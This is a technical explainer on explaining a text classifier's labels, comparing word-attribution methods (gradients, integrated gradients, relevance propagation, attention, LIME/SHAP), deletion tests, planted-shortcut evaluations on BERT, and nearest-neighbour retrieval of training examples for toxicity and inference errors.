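An investigator who has the classifier's weights can score words without removing any. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust the weights, computes how steeply the label's score rises or falls as each number in each token's embedding increases. For BERT-base, this gives 768 slopes per token, called the gradient, and gradient-based methods differ in how they turn these slopes into one score per token.

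**Gradient size** is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes (the L2 norm) or the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm). It measures how strongly a small change to the word's embedding would affect the score, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether the word raised or lowered the score.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products. The sum, which can be positive or negative, estimates how much the score would change if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stayed constant.

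**Integrated gradients** drops that assumption. A very confident classifier can have slopes near zero even at words that matter, because small changes no longer affect its output. The method therefore starts from a baseline b that stands for missing information, such as a list of zeros or the embedding of the mask token, and moves towards the real text x in m steps. It averages the slopes along the way and multiplies them by the distance travelled:

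IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f( b + (k/m)(x − b) )

In this formula, ∇ᵢ f is the list of slopes for token i, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

The "not good" example shows how gradient times input and integrated gradients relate to occlusion and Shapley values. Suppose each word's presence could vary from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), with a for "not" and b for "good". The simplest formula that matches all four probabilities is 0.5 − 0.1a + 0.4b − 0.6ab. When a and b are both 1, the slopes are −0.7 for "not" and −0.2 for "good", so gradient times input gives the occlusion scores. Averaged as a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the slopes are −0.4 and +0.1, so integrated gradients gives the Shapley values. A real transformer's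 output is much less regular than this formula, so the four methods usually give four different answers.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the label's score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 1.0 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get 0.75 and 0.25. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes the governing principle as a conservation law that keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer. The relevance that reaches a token's embedding is the token's score.

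Attention and normalisation layers multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, so simple proportional shares don't work there. AttnLRP, a 2024 version for transformers, has special rules for these layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the procedure as the input times a modified gradient, which takes a single backward pass. The method used to need separate code for each model design. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids this by defining the rules for basic mathematical operations, and its software handled all but one of the 31,465 operations in 15 different models.

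The table compares what each method needs for a text of N words. The last row refers to the attention weights that the model computes anyway.

| Method | Access | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Confidence | N + 1 runs |
| Exact Shapley values | Confidence | 2ᴺ runs |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Confidence | Usually hundreds or thousands of runs |
| Gradient size, gradient times input | Weights | One run and one backward pass |
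| Integrated gradients | Weights | One run and one backward pass per step, often 16 to 100 steps |
| Relevance propagation | Weights, and rules for each operation | One run and one backward pass |
| Attention weights | Internal values | One run |

### Planting a shortcut to test the scores

Word scores are hard to test because nobody knows which words a transformer really used. Bastings and colleagues solved this in 2021 by making invented tokens decide the label, so they knew which words the model should rely on. They added these tokens to the training data of SST-2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

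They planted three types of shortcut. In the single-token type, one invented token always meant label 0 and another always meant label 1. In the token-in-context type, those tokens decided the label only if a third invented token was also in the text. In the ordered-pair type, both tokens were in the text, and whichever came first decided the label. The two-token types imitate natural shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone means little.

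To plant a shortcut, the researchers copied randomly chosen examples, inserted the tokens at random places and set the label to match. The training data grew by 20%. For the two-token types, they also put single invented tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model could not rely on one token alone.

They then trained two kinds of classifier on the data, BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. On test sets where every example contained a shortcut, BERT labelled 99.91% correctly on average and the LSTM 99.95%. Control models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens were therefore the only useful evidence in those test sets, and the models trained with shortcuts were using them. Those models' accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so they were still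 doing the original task.

Bastings and colleagues measured how well each method found the planted tokens. Precision is the share of the top-scoring tokens that were planted, taking the top one for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. Mean rank is how far down the list someone has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens, so the best possible value is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. The table gives precision for BERT, with the mean rank in brackets. Integrated gradients used raw scores, 100 steps and the mask token as its baseline. LIME used 3,000 copies of each input and replaced words with the unknown-word token.

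| Data and shortcut | Gradient size | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 (1) | 0.29 (17) | 0.71 (2) | 0.98 (1) |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 (2) | 0.58 (17) | 0.58 (13) | 0.88 (7) |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 (2) | 0.31 (24) | 0.71 (6) | 0.77 (5) |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 (1) | 0.59 (106) | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 (2) | 0.35 (214) | 0.62 (110) | 0.77 (97) |
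| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 (2) | 0.50 (189) | 0.61 (82) | 0.71 (56) |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 (1) | 0.41 (33) | 0.69 (4) | 1.00 (1) |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 (2) | 0.43 (88) | 0.50 (63) | 0.59 (77) |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 (2) | 0.47 (69) | 0.47 (40) | 0.78 (21) |

Gradient size, which some researchers had dismissed because it has no sign, found the planted tokens almost every time. Integrated gradients did much worse, even in this configuration, the best overall of those tested. With a baseline of zeros, it had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

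The ranks show a problem that precision doesn't. On IMDB's token-in-context shortcut, LIME had a precision of 0.77 but a mean rank of 97. It usually ranked one of the two tokens near the top but often ranked the other too low for anyone to notice.

Small changes to a method greatly affected its precision. Averaging the 768 slopes instead of measuring their size cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, because positive and negative slopes cancel out. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time. For LIME, using 1,000 copies instead of 100 raised precision on the toxicity data's single-token shortcut from 0.67 to 0.98, but using 3,000 added little.

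The methods ranked differently on the LSTM, where gradient times input found every single-token shortcut and gradient size had a precision of only about 0.5 on the two-token types. The results also come from one training run per model, on English text with two labels. The planted tokens decided the label completely, whereas a natural shortcut such as "pee" only makes one label more likely. The experiment is strong evidence for using gradient size to look for shortcut words in BERT, but weak evidence about other model designs.

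### Deletion tests and their flaw

Most researchers test scores by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the output, f(x), changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is f(x) − f(x without the top words), and a large value means the words were necessary. Sufficiency is f(x) − f(the top words alone), and a small value means those words were enough to support the label.

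In the "not good" example, the probability of "negative" is 0.8, and both occlusion and Shapley values give "not" the larger score. Without "not", the probability falls to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.7. With "not" alone, the probability is 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.2. Both measures support choosing "not", but neither shows that occlusion and Shapley values score "good" differently.

Like edits that only drop words, these tests give the classifier fragments that were rare in its training data. A drop in confidence may mean that the words mattered, or only that the text has become strange. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says that scores should predict the effects of changes to the input, and that the changes should be of a kind the model was trained on. By this standard, ordinary removal fails the second condition, while gradients fail the first because they describe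 only tiny changes. Consistent with this view, Bastings and colleagues found that LIME mostly did better with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. They suggest this is because only the unknown-word token appeared during fine-tuning.

One remedy, called ROAR, is to remove the top words from the training data too and retrain the model. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), which reviews these tests for its work on video, says that ROAR was designed to separate importance from the strangeness of the input. The shape of the gaps can itself reveal the label, so a later method, ROAD, fills them with plausible content instead of retraining. Retraining is also a problem for someone investigating a single odd label, because the retrained classifier is not the one that produced it.

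Better filler doesn't fully solve the problem either. For images, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacements that remove information most effectively also move the image furthest and most quickly away from normal data. Filling the gaps with a generative model did not resolve this in that study.

Tests can also contradict each other. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a case where the explanations that needed the fewest removals to flip the label had the worst sufficiency. Deletion tests also give an advantage to methods that score words by deleting them, since the test and the method use nearly the same operation. A good result in a deletion test is a reason to look at the words a method picks out, but it doesn't show that the method found everything the classifier used.

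### Tests on larger language models

Many people now classify text by asking a large language model for the label. The method that did best on BERT does badly on these models, at least in deletion tests. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested word scores on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Then they kept only those tokens and measured how much of the probability remained. The table gives the gap between the two results, summed over different numbers of tokens, and larger gaps are better. IMDb tests sentiment, and SQuAD tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage.

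| Method | IMDb | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| Gradient | 0.06 | −3.27 |
| Gradient times input | 1.69 | 29.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.12 | 61.61 |
| Attention, averaged | 11.53 | 72.40 |
| Attention rollout | 7.14 | 28.85 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 30.17 | 74.78 |

Plain gradients did no better than random scores on either dataset, and both did poorly. Every other method in the table did far worse on IMDb than on SQuAD. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to the answer to a SQuAD question usually being in one short phrase, while the sentiment of a film review is spread over many words. The best method was the researchers' own, a relative of relevance propagation that sends the label's direction backwards through a simplified copy of the network. Zeroed embeddings are still unnatural inputs, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

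Huang and Chan found that some newer tests favor methods that give high scores to many words, even if the scores are random. These tests use a word's score to set the chance that the word stays in the text, so higher scores keep more of the text. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also got a better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089, because more of the text was kept.

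Huang and Chan corrected for this by rescaling each method's scores so that all methods kept the same expected share of words. Most methods then beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept. In the comprehensiveness tests on SST-2, which used Llama and Mistral, only Huang and Chan's own method beat random scores with one model, and no method did with the other. They could not tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

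A short list of words can also do well in a deletion test and still leave out much of the evidence. On HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that masking the words chosen by integrated gradients greatly reduced accuracy. But the chosen words were often a small set of explicitly toxic terms, and the method missed words that were offensive only in context. Someone investigating why a model labelled a harmless comment toxic may need to find words whose meaning depends on context.

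### Whether attention explains anything

Attention weights look like ready-made word scores. BERT runs twelve attention calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer. The simplest method takes the last layer's weights from the classification token to each of the other tokens and averages them over the heads. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to trace information back to the input.

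The way attention works gives good reason to doubt that attention weights show which words led to the label. Every layer mixes the words, so a large weight on the position of "pee" in the last layer is not necessarily a large weight on that word. The model also multiplies each weight by the token's value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector adds little. Finally, attention weights are never negative, so they can't show which label a word supported.

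Jain and Wallace started the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that changing the attention weights in a text classifier often had little effect on its predictions, according to the summary in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). If quite different weights lead to the same label, the original weights can hardly be the reason for it. Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion, also in 2019.

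Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this objection does not rule out a role for attention in explanations. The objection does have a gap. Even if a different set of weights leads to the same label, that doesn't show that the model ignored the weights it actually used.

Attention contains information about language. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes earlier studies in which some of BERT's heads followed particular grammatical relations or attended to a fixed position, such as the next word. These patterns show which words the model connects, but a grammatical link may have nothing to do with the label.

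Recent results are mixed. In Jantsch and colleagues' tests, averaged attention did slightly better than integrated gradients on IMDb and clearly better on SQuAD, so attention must have some value as a guide. Attention rollout, the more elaborate version, did worse than both. Kancharla also found that rollout in a small version of BERT often favoured the classification token and punctuation over words with sentiment, though this comparison was only by eye.

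Combining attention with gradients is a reasonable compromise. The method multiplies each attention weight by the slope of the label's score with respect to that weight. This ties the result to the label and shows whether increasing the weight would raise or lower the label's score. Attention alone is best used to choose candidate words for an editing test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly calls attention alone at best a partial explanation, because it does not show why the model's attention to a word mattered.

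### When methods disagree, and when they agree

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) measured how far five methods agreed: SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient times input, and attention times gradient. The researchers used DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, to sort summaries of medical papers into five categories without training it on any of them.

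For each text and each pair of methods, the Jaccard index measured the overlap between the two methods' lists of the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The index is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two. Two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens score 10/30, or 0.33.

| Category | Correctly labelled | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms (tumours) | 85.7% | 0.335 |
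| Cardiovascular | 84.2% | 0.282 |
| Digestive | 76.7% | 0.299 |
| Nervous system | 74.5% | 0.242 |
| General | 6.0% | 0.171 |

Even in the best case, two methods shared only about half of their top tokens on average, although all five picked "metastatic" for the tumour text. In the "general" category, no token was on all five lists, and LIME and occlusion had an agreement of 0.036, or about one token in common.

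Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues suggest that low agreement could serve as a warning that a prediction is unreliable, but there is little evidence for this. The accuracy figures come from 1,000 texts per category, but the agreement figures come from only one text per category, and the classifier had labelled all five of those texts correctly. The disagreement on the "general" text is therefore about a correct label. With a single text, it is also impossible to tell whether the category or something peculiar to that text caused the disagreement.

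Their analysis of five apparent errors in the "general" category is more useful for explaining a single label. In a text about the safety of outpatient lung biopsies, which the classifier labelled as being about tumours, SHAP gave "biopsy" the dominant score. In a text on throat infections, also labelled as tumours, the scores went to words such as "it" and "diagnose" and showed no medical pattern. A third text described how infected cells become malignant. The classifier chose "neoplasms", which the researchers consider correct even though the dataset label is "general". Word scores could not have settled that case because the problem was in the reference label.

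High agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input with the measured effects of switching off or turning up parts of a language model's representation. The methods agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but poorly with the measured effects. The parts were features inside the model, not words, so the result may not carry over exactly to word scores. But several of these methods use the same gradients, and methods with a shared weakness can easily give the same wrong answer.

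In the same paper, the methods recognised sentiment inserted into a text much better than sentiment deleted from it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 for insertions and 0.52 for deletions. Word scores have the same weakness by design, since they cover only the words that are present. For example, they won't show that a classifier misjudged a reply because the comment before it was missing.

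Another test measures plausibility, which is how well a method's highlights agree with the words that people marked as important. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, ran this test on twelve established methods. For sentences labelled as ungrammatical, none of the twelve matched these marks better than random marking did. For SST-2, attention in the last layer matched the human marks better than integrated gradients did, scoring 0.327 against 0.287 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mihaila used only texts that BERT had labelled correctly. When a label is wrong, the words that a sensible reader would mark are often not the ones the classifier used, so a method that highlights them may hide the cause. Only experiments with users can show whether highlights help people catch wrong labels.

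### Which method to use with which access

If the classifier returns only labels, occlusion will give most words a score of zero, because removing a single word rarely flips the label. LIME is more useful because it removes many words at once, and its linear model can show which words tend to be present when the label stays the same.

Occlusion is the natural first method for explaining a label or confidence score, because it takes little compute and directly predicts what deleting a word would do. LIME or KernelSHAP can then find words that matter only in combination with others, but they need enough runs of the classifier. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for explaining transformers, describes 10 to 100 runs as typical, but LIME needed about 1,000 to work well on BERT in the planted-shortcut tests. Kancharla saw SHAP's scores change noticeably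 when the method was repeated, so it is worth applying either method twice with different random seeds and keeping only the words that score high both times.

Attention weights can also add candidates to the list, but an edit to the input should confirm each one before anyone treats it as a cause.

When all the weights of a BERT-like classifier are available, gradient size is the best first choice for finding a word or pair of words that triggers a label. It doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the label's score, so the investigator should then replace each of the top words and see which way the score moves. The investigator should also check the software's settings, because Poché and colleagues' library multiplies gradients by the input by default, and on BERT that product did far worse than gradient size.

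**All the weights of a larger language model.** Plain gradients are a poor choice on current evidence. Relevance propagation and related methods are more promising, and integrated gradients is an alternative with wider software support. Whichever method is used, editing the top-scoring words in natural ways matters more here because tests of the methods have given such inconsistent results.

An investigator who has the training data and can retrain the classifier can repeat the planted-shortcut test on it. They plant a shortcut like the one they suspect, train a second copy, check that it has learned the shortcut, and see which method ranks the planted tokens highest. That method is then a well-founded choice for explaining the original classifier's unexpected label. The test takes a moderate amount of computing for a model of BERT's size. All of Bastings and colleagues' experiments together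 took 35 hours on Google's specialised AI chips.

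## Retrieving the most similar training examples

Word scores can point to "pee" as the reason for the dog comment's label, but they don't explain why the classifier treats that word as toxic. If most training comments containing "pee" were insults, that would be a likely explanation. The quickest way to check is to retrieve the comment's nearest neighbours in the training data and read them with their labels.

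### The search, step by step

*Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that needs the training texts, their labels and the classifier's internal values, but no gradients or retraining.

1. Run every training text through the classifier once. Store the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at the classification token, together with the text's label.
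2. For each of the 768 dimensions, compute the mean and standard deviation over the training texts. Subtract the mean from each stored number and divide by the standard deviation, so that a few dimensions with a wide spread don't dominate the distances. With a large training set, a sample is enough for this step.
3. Run the text in question through the same classifier and normalise its numbers with the same means and standard deviations.
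4. Compute the squared distance to every stored text, d = Σ (aⱼ − bⱼ)², where a and b are the two lists of numbers.
5. Take the k texts with the smallest distances and read them with their labels.

The 160,000 Wikipedia comments would take up about half a gigabyte in this form. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021), the search took less than 0.0001 seconds per text, compared with about five minutes for a gradient-based estimate of influence through BERT's top five layers.

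### Weighing the neighbours' labels

A weighted vote summarises the neighbours' labels and gives closer neighbours more weight. The weight of neighbour i is

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T)

The sum is over the k neighbours, and the temperature T sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose a comment's nearest neighbour is toxic, at a squared distance of 1, and the next two are non-toxic, at 2 and 4. With T = 1, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The toxic neighbour outweighs the two non-toxic ones by 0.71 to 0.29, so the predicted label is "toxic". With T = 10, the weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, and the predicted label is "non-toxic".

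Real distances are much larger than in this example. After normalisation, the squared distance between two random training texts averages about 1,536, twice the number of dimensions. If the two nearest neighbours' squared distances from the input differ by only 10, a temperature of 1 gives the closer one about 22,000 times the weight of the other, so the vote just repeats the nearest neighbour's label. Rajani and colleagues therefore chose the temperature T using validation data. They also used the vote to find wrong training labels and to replace BERT's answer when its confidence was low.

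### Choosing the layer, the distance and k

Rajani and colleagues got the best results from the classification token in the last layer. Averaging over all tokens, or taking the largest value in each dimension, helped less. They appear to have judged these options by how well the neighbours predicted the correct label, so the layer they favoured may not be the best one for explaining a wrong label.

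In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues tested the choice of layer and distance more directly. In one test, they checked how often the nearest training example had the label the model predicted. In another, they randomly merged a dataset's original classes into two new ones, trained a model on the merged labels, and checked how often the nearest example came from the same original class. If cats and frogs were merged, for instance, a cat's nearest neighbour should be another cat.

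| Distance and layer | Same label | Same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, last layer | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cosine, last layer | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Dot product, last layer | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Euclidean, all layers | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Cosine, all layers | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Cosine, raw input | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. The dot product also grows with magnitude, so a few training examples with unusually large vectors were the nearest neighbours of many unrelated inputs. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity gave nearly the same results in the last layer, and either is a reasonable choice.

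Using all the layers retrieved more examples from the right original class. On some datasets, though, the ranking of training examples hardly changed when Hanawa and colleagues replaced the trained network with an untrained one, so the examples retrieved on those datasets had little to do with what the model had learned. The averages in the table combine images, text and tabular data, and the paper examines a convolutional network and an LSTM most closely, so the exact figures may not hold for BERT.

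The representations should also come from the classifier under investigation, not from a general-purpose embedding model. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this with a known shortcut in language inference, where models tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. For sentence pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled "entailment", they measured the word overlap within the training pairs that each method retrieved. The nearest neighbours in the fine-tuned BERT had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. Neighbours from Sentence-BERT, a general model for comparing sentences, averaged 0.39, so they did not reveal the shortcut.

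The best k depends on how the neighbours will be used. Rajani and colleagues used 16 neighbours for a training set of 1,666 examples and 64 for one of about 163,000. Those numbers suit a vote among the neighbours' labels, but few people will read 64 texts to explain one label, and four or five are often enough to suggest a pattern.

### Colour words and negation in language inference

The 1,666 examples came from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". One test pair had the premise "A man wearing a white shirt and an orange shirt jumped into the air" and the hypothesis "A man's feet are not touching the ground". The correct label is "entailment", but BERT predicted "contradiction".

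All four nearest neighbours had the label "contradiction", and all four mentioned colours and described what someone was wearing. One was about a woman in a purple dress and black boots, and another was about a young lady in purple and black running past an orange cone. BERT could therefore have linked either colour words or clothing to contradiction. Rajani and colleagues concluded that it was colour words because LIME gave them high scores.

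They then trained BERT on a larger version of the data, which included copies that crowd workers had edited just enough to change the label. The new model labelled the pair correctly, and LIME no longer highlighted the colours. However, the edits had introduced another shortcut. The word "not" appeared in about 37% of the original training examples and about 60% of the enlarged set. On a pair whose hypothesis ended "while the other is not", BERT's answer changed from the correct "neutral" to "contradiction". The four nearest neighbours now all had "not" in the hypothesis, and three were labelled "contradiction". LIME again confirmed the pattern, giving "not" the highest score. BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs that contained a negation was also 10% lower than before the enlargement.

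The rule "not means contradiction" is still too simple. For the pair about the jumping man, the retrained model's four nearest neighbours also had a negation in the hypothesis, but all four were labelled "entailment", which the model also predicted. Neighbours can suggest that a word matters without showing which label it favours in general. These cases are illustrations, and Rajani and colleagues did not count how often the neighbours of a misclassified example revealed no pattern.

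### Neighbours for 28 puzzling toxicity labels

For each of the 28 surprising errors in their sample, Ebert and colleagues retrieved five neighbours and looked for a rationale, meaning a plausible reason for the wrong label. They repeated this with four representations of the comments.

The first vector is built from word scores. It has one position for every token in BERT's vocabulary, holding that token's score in the comment, measured by gradient size. If a token occurs more than once, its highest score counts. All but the five highest scores are set to zero, and the vector is scaled to length 1. The researchers found the neighbours more informative with five tokens than with all of them, because the many low-scoring words together add noise to the comparison.

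Suppose, for illustration, that the dog comment has scores of 0.6 for "pee", 0.3 for "dogs" and 0.2 for "po", and the comment "i am going to pee on you!" has 0.8 for "pee", 0.3 for "on" and 0.2 for the exclamation mark. Only "pee" is in both, so the cosine similarity is 0.48/(0.70 × 0.88) = 0.78. A harmless comment with 0.5 for "dogs" and 0.5 for "nice" has a similarity of only 0.30. The search therefore favours comments that share the word that most influenced the classifier, even if they are about something else.

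The second representation replaces the word scores with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly a word is associated with a label. If 10% of all comments are toxic but 60% of those containing "pee" are, the PMI of "pee" and "toxic" is ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. The third is the average of the embeddings of all the comment's tokens, and the fourth is BERT's final representation, which Rajani and colleagues used.

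| Representation | Errors with a rationale, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Word scores | 22 |
| PMI | 20 |
| Average embedding | 9 |
| BERT's final representation | 6 |

For "dogs pee more than they poo", the three nearest neighbours by word scores were "i am going to pee on you!", a drawn-out misspelling of "penis" that begins with "peee", and "how big is your pee pee". All three have the reference label "toxic". They suggest that the classifier learned "pee" from insults and sexual remarks and reacts to it whatever the context.

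The classifier also mislabelled the comment "::: fine with me . ck" as toxic, for a reason that would have been much harder to guess. The highest word score was for "ck", which explains little by itself. The neighbours were comments whose writers had broken up swear words with dots, slashes or smileys, perhaps to get past a filter, leaving "ck" as a separate token. A third comment used a swear word to praise the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and its neighbours were hostile comments containing the same word.

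Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as surprising, or as a good rationale, is subjective, and that the gap between 22 and 20 may not be significant. The count also favours representations built from words, because they retrieve texts that share a striking word, which a reader notices at once. If BERT's final representation retrieves texts that share a tone or sentence structure, the reader may see no rationale, even if that feature affected the label. The 22 therefore measures how often people found a plausible reason, whether or not that reason affected the label.

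Because PMI needs no access to the inside of the model, someone with only the training data and the predicted label can use it to find neighbours that are nearly as suggestive. But they won't know whether the classifier uses the words that PMI identifies.

Ebert and colleagues searched only among training examples that carried the predicted label. This makes a rationale easier to find but hides any evidence against it. An investigator should repeat the search over the whole training set and count how many comments with "pee" have each label. Many harmless comments with "pee" would make the explanation much less convincing.

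### From single neighbours to clusters

Clustering the same representations can reveal patterns that are hard to notice when examining one label at a time. Ebert and colleagues sorted 2,500 IMDB reviews that their classifier had labelled negative into five clusters using k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points. With word scores, the top tokens in one small cluster were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", and 98% of the reviews in that cluster contained a numeric rating such as "3 out of 10".

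That cluster held half of the sample's 245 reviews with ratings. Most of the other reviews with ratings had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens, so the classifier may have relied more on other words in them. A variant that weighted the tokens' embeddings by the word scores found a similar cluster, in which 93% of the reviews had ratings, but the representations without word scores did not. In the best cluster from BERT's final representation, 12% of the reviews had ratings, hardly more than the 10% in the whole sample. Word scores from integrated gradients did no better, with 13%, which fits that method's poor results on planted shortcuts in BERT. PMI also failed, because a token like "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews.

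Clusters can also help in choosing new training examples to correct the classifier. Among 487 test comments containing "gay", some clusters consisted of non-toxic comments in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" also had high scores. The classifier already handles neutral discussions of sexuality fairly well, so new examples meant to correct its handling of "gay" should use the word in other contexts.

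Lists of word scores leave out word order, word position and text length, so they can't reveal a shortcut that depends on any of these.

### Why the final representation worked in one study and not in the other

Rajani and colleagues found two clear shortcuts by retrieving similar training examples with BERT's final representation. Ebert and colleagues used the same representation but found a rationale for only 6 of 28 errors. No experiment has isolated why the results differed, but several differences between the studies probably contributed.

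Fine-tuning can group a model's representations by label. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, examined five sizes of BERT on a task that sorts questions into 50 categories. They divided the representations into clusters that each contained only one label. The last layer needed between 110 and 399 clusters before fine-tuning, depending on the model, and 51 or 52 afterwards, almost one per label. If a toxicity classifier changes in the same way, a comment that it wrongly labels toxic will land among toxic comments in general, and its nearest neighbours may have little in common except the label. The results from Hanawa and colleagues fit this account, since the last layer was good at matching labels but no better than the raw input at matching the original classes.

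This account is incomplete because fine-tuning doesn't erase the differences between texts with the same label. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on toxic comments and on language inference, and compared the spread of representations within each label to the distance between labels. The ratio of spread to distance fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. They apparently measured the representations at every token, so those at the classification token alone could still vary less.

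The representations of examples with the same label can contain usable detail even when they have almost merged. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object grouped under five labels. By clustering the final representations within each label, they recovered the ten original kinds well enough to classify new images with over 93% accuracy. A text classifier may also keep such detail, but it may affect the distances between examples so little that a simple search for the nearest ones misses it.

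The type of shortcut also matters. Word scores are ideal for matching "pee" because it is a single token. The colour shortcut involved a category of words. None of the four neighbours of the jumping man example mentioned white, and only one mentioned orange, so a search by shared tokens would probably have missed at least three of them. BERT's final representation can place "purple" near "orange" because both words affect the label in the same way. Word overlap between two sentences, the shortcut that Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied, isn't tied to any particular word.

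The strength of the shortcut also seems to matter. Ebert and colleagues tested all the representations on SST-2 with planted pairs of tokens that completely determined the label. BERT's final representation put all 227 planted examples that the model had assigned to one label into a single cluster, which contained no other examples. The same representation failed on the numeric ratings in IMDB, which are only one of many signs of a negative review.

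Running both searches is sensible. If one word seems to be responsible for the label, searching by word scores is the better choice. If no word stands out, or the high-scoring words seem to belong to a category, searching by final representation may find texts that share something less obvious.

### What neighbours add to word scores, and what they lack

Neighbours can suggest why the classifier came to rely on a word. The score for "ck" made sense only alongside the neighbours with broken-up swear words. Neighbours also reveal problems in the training data, such as wrong labels. One of the negation neighbours was labelled "entailment", although its premise described people looking through microscopes and its hypothesis was that they were not. If even the nearest neighbour is unusually far away, the text may be unlike anything in the training data. To judge whether the distance is unusual,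 the investigator can compare it with the nearest-neighbour distances of ordinary test texts.

Word scores show which part of the text to edit, and they need no training data. Some methods also show whether a word raised or lowered the label's score. With neighbours, the reader has to work out what the texts have in common, and people can find a common feature in almost any four sentences. Ebert and colleagues therefore mark the high-scoring words that the text shares with each neighbour. This identifies the words that made the two texts similar, although some of the overlap is meaningless. For example, two of the dog comment's five highest-scoring tokens were the special tokens that BERT adds to every text.

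Neighbours are most useful as a source of hypotheses to test. For the jumping man, one could replace "a white shirt and an orange shirt" with "a long shirt and a loose shirt" and see whether BERT still predicts "contradiction". This would separate the effect of colour from that of clothing more directly than LIME does.

### Similarity is not cause

Pezeshkpour and colleagues state that there is "no guarantee that similarity reflects 'influence' at all". If a close neighbour were removed from the training set, the classifier might still learn the same thing from hundreds of other examples.

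Rajani and colleagues tested whether the retrieved examples matter to the classifier by removing the 10% of their 1,666 training examples that were most often among the 16 nearest neighbours of other training examples. They retrained BERT from the start and averaged the results over three random seeds. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points, compared with 1.2 points when they removed the same number at random. Raising the share to 30% lowered accuracy by a further 6 points, compared with 4 for random removal. Frequently retrieved examples therefore matter to the classifier as a whole. These results do little to explain a single label, though, because the researchers didn't remove the neighbours of a particular text and check whether its label changed.

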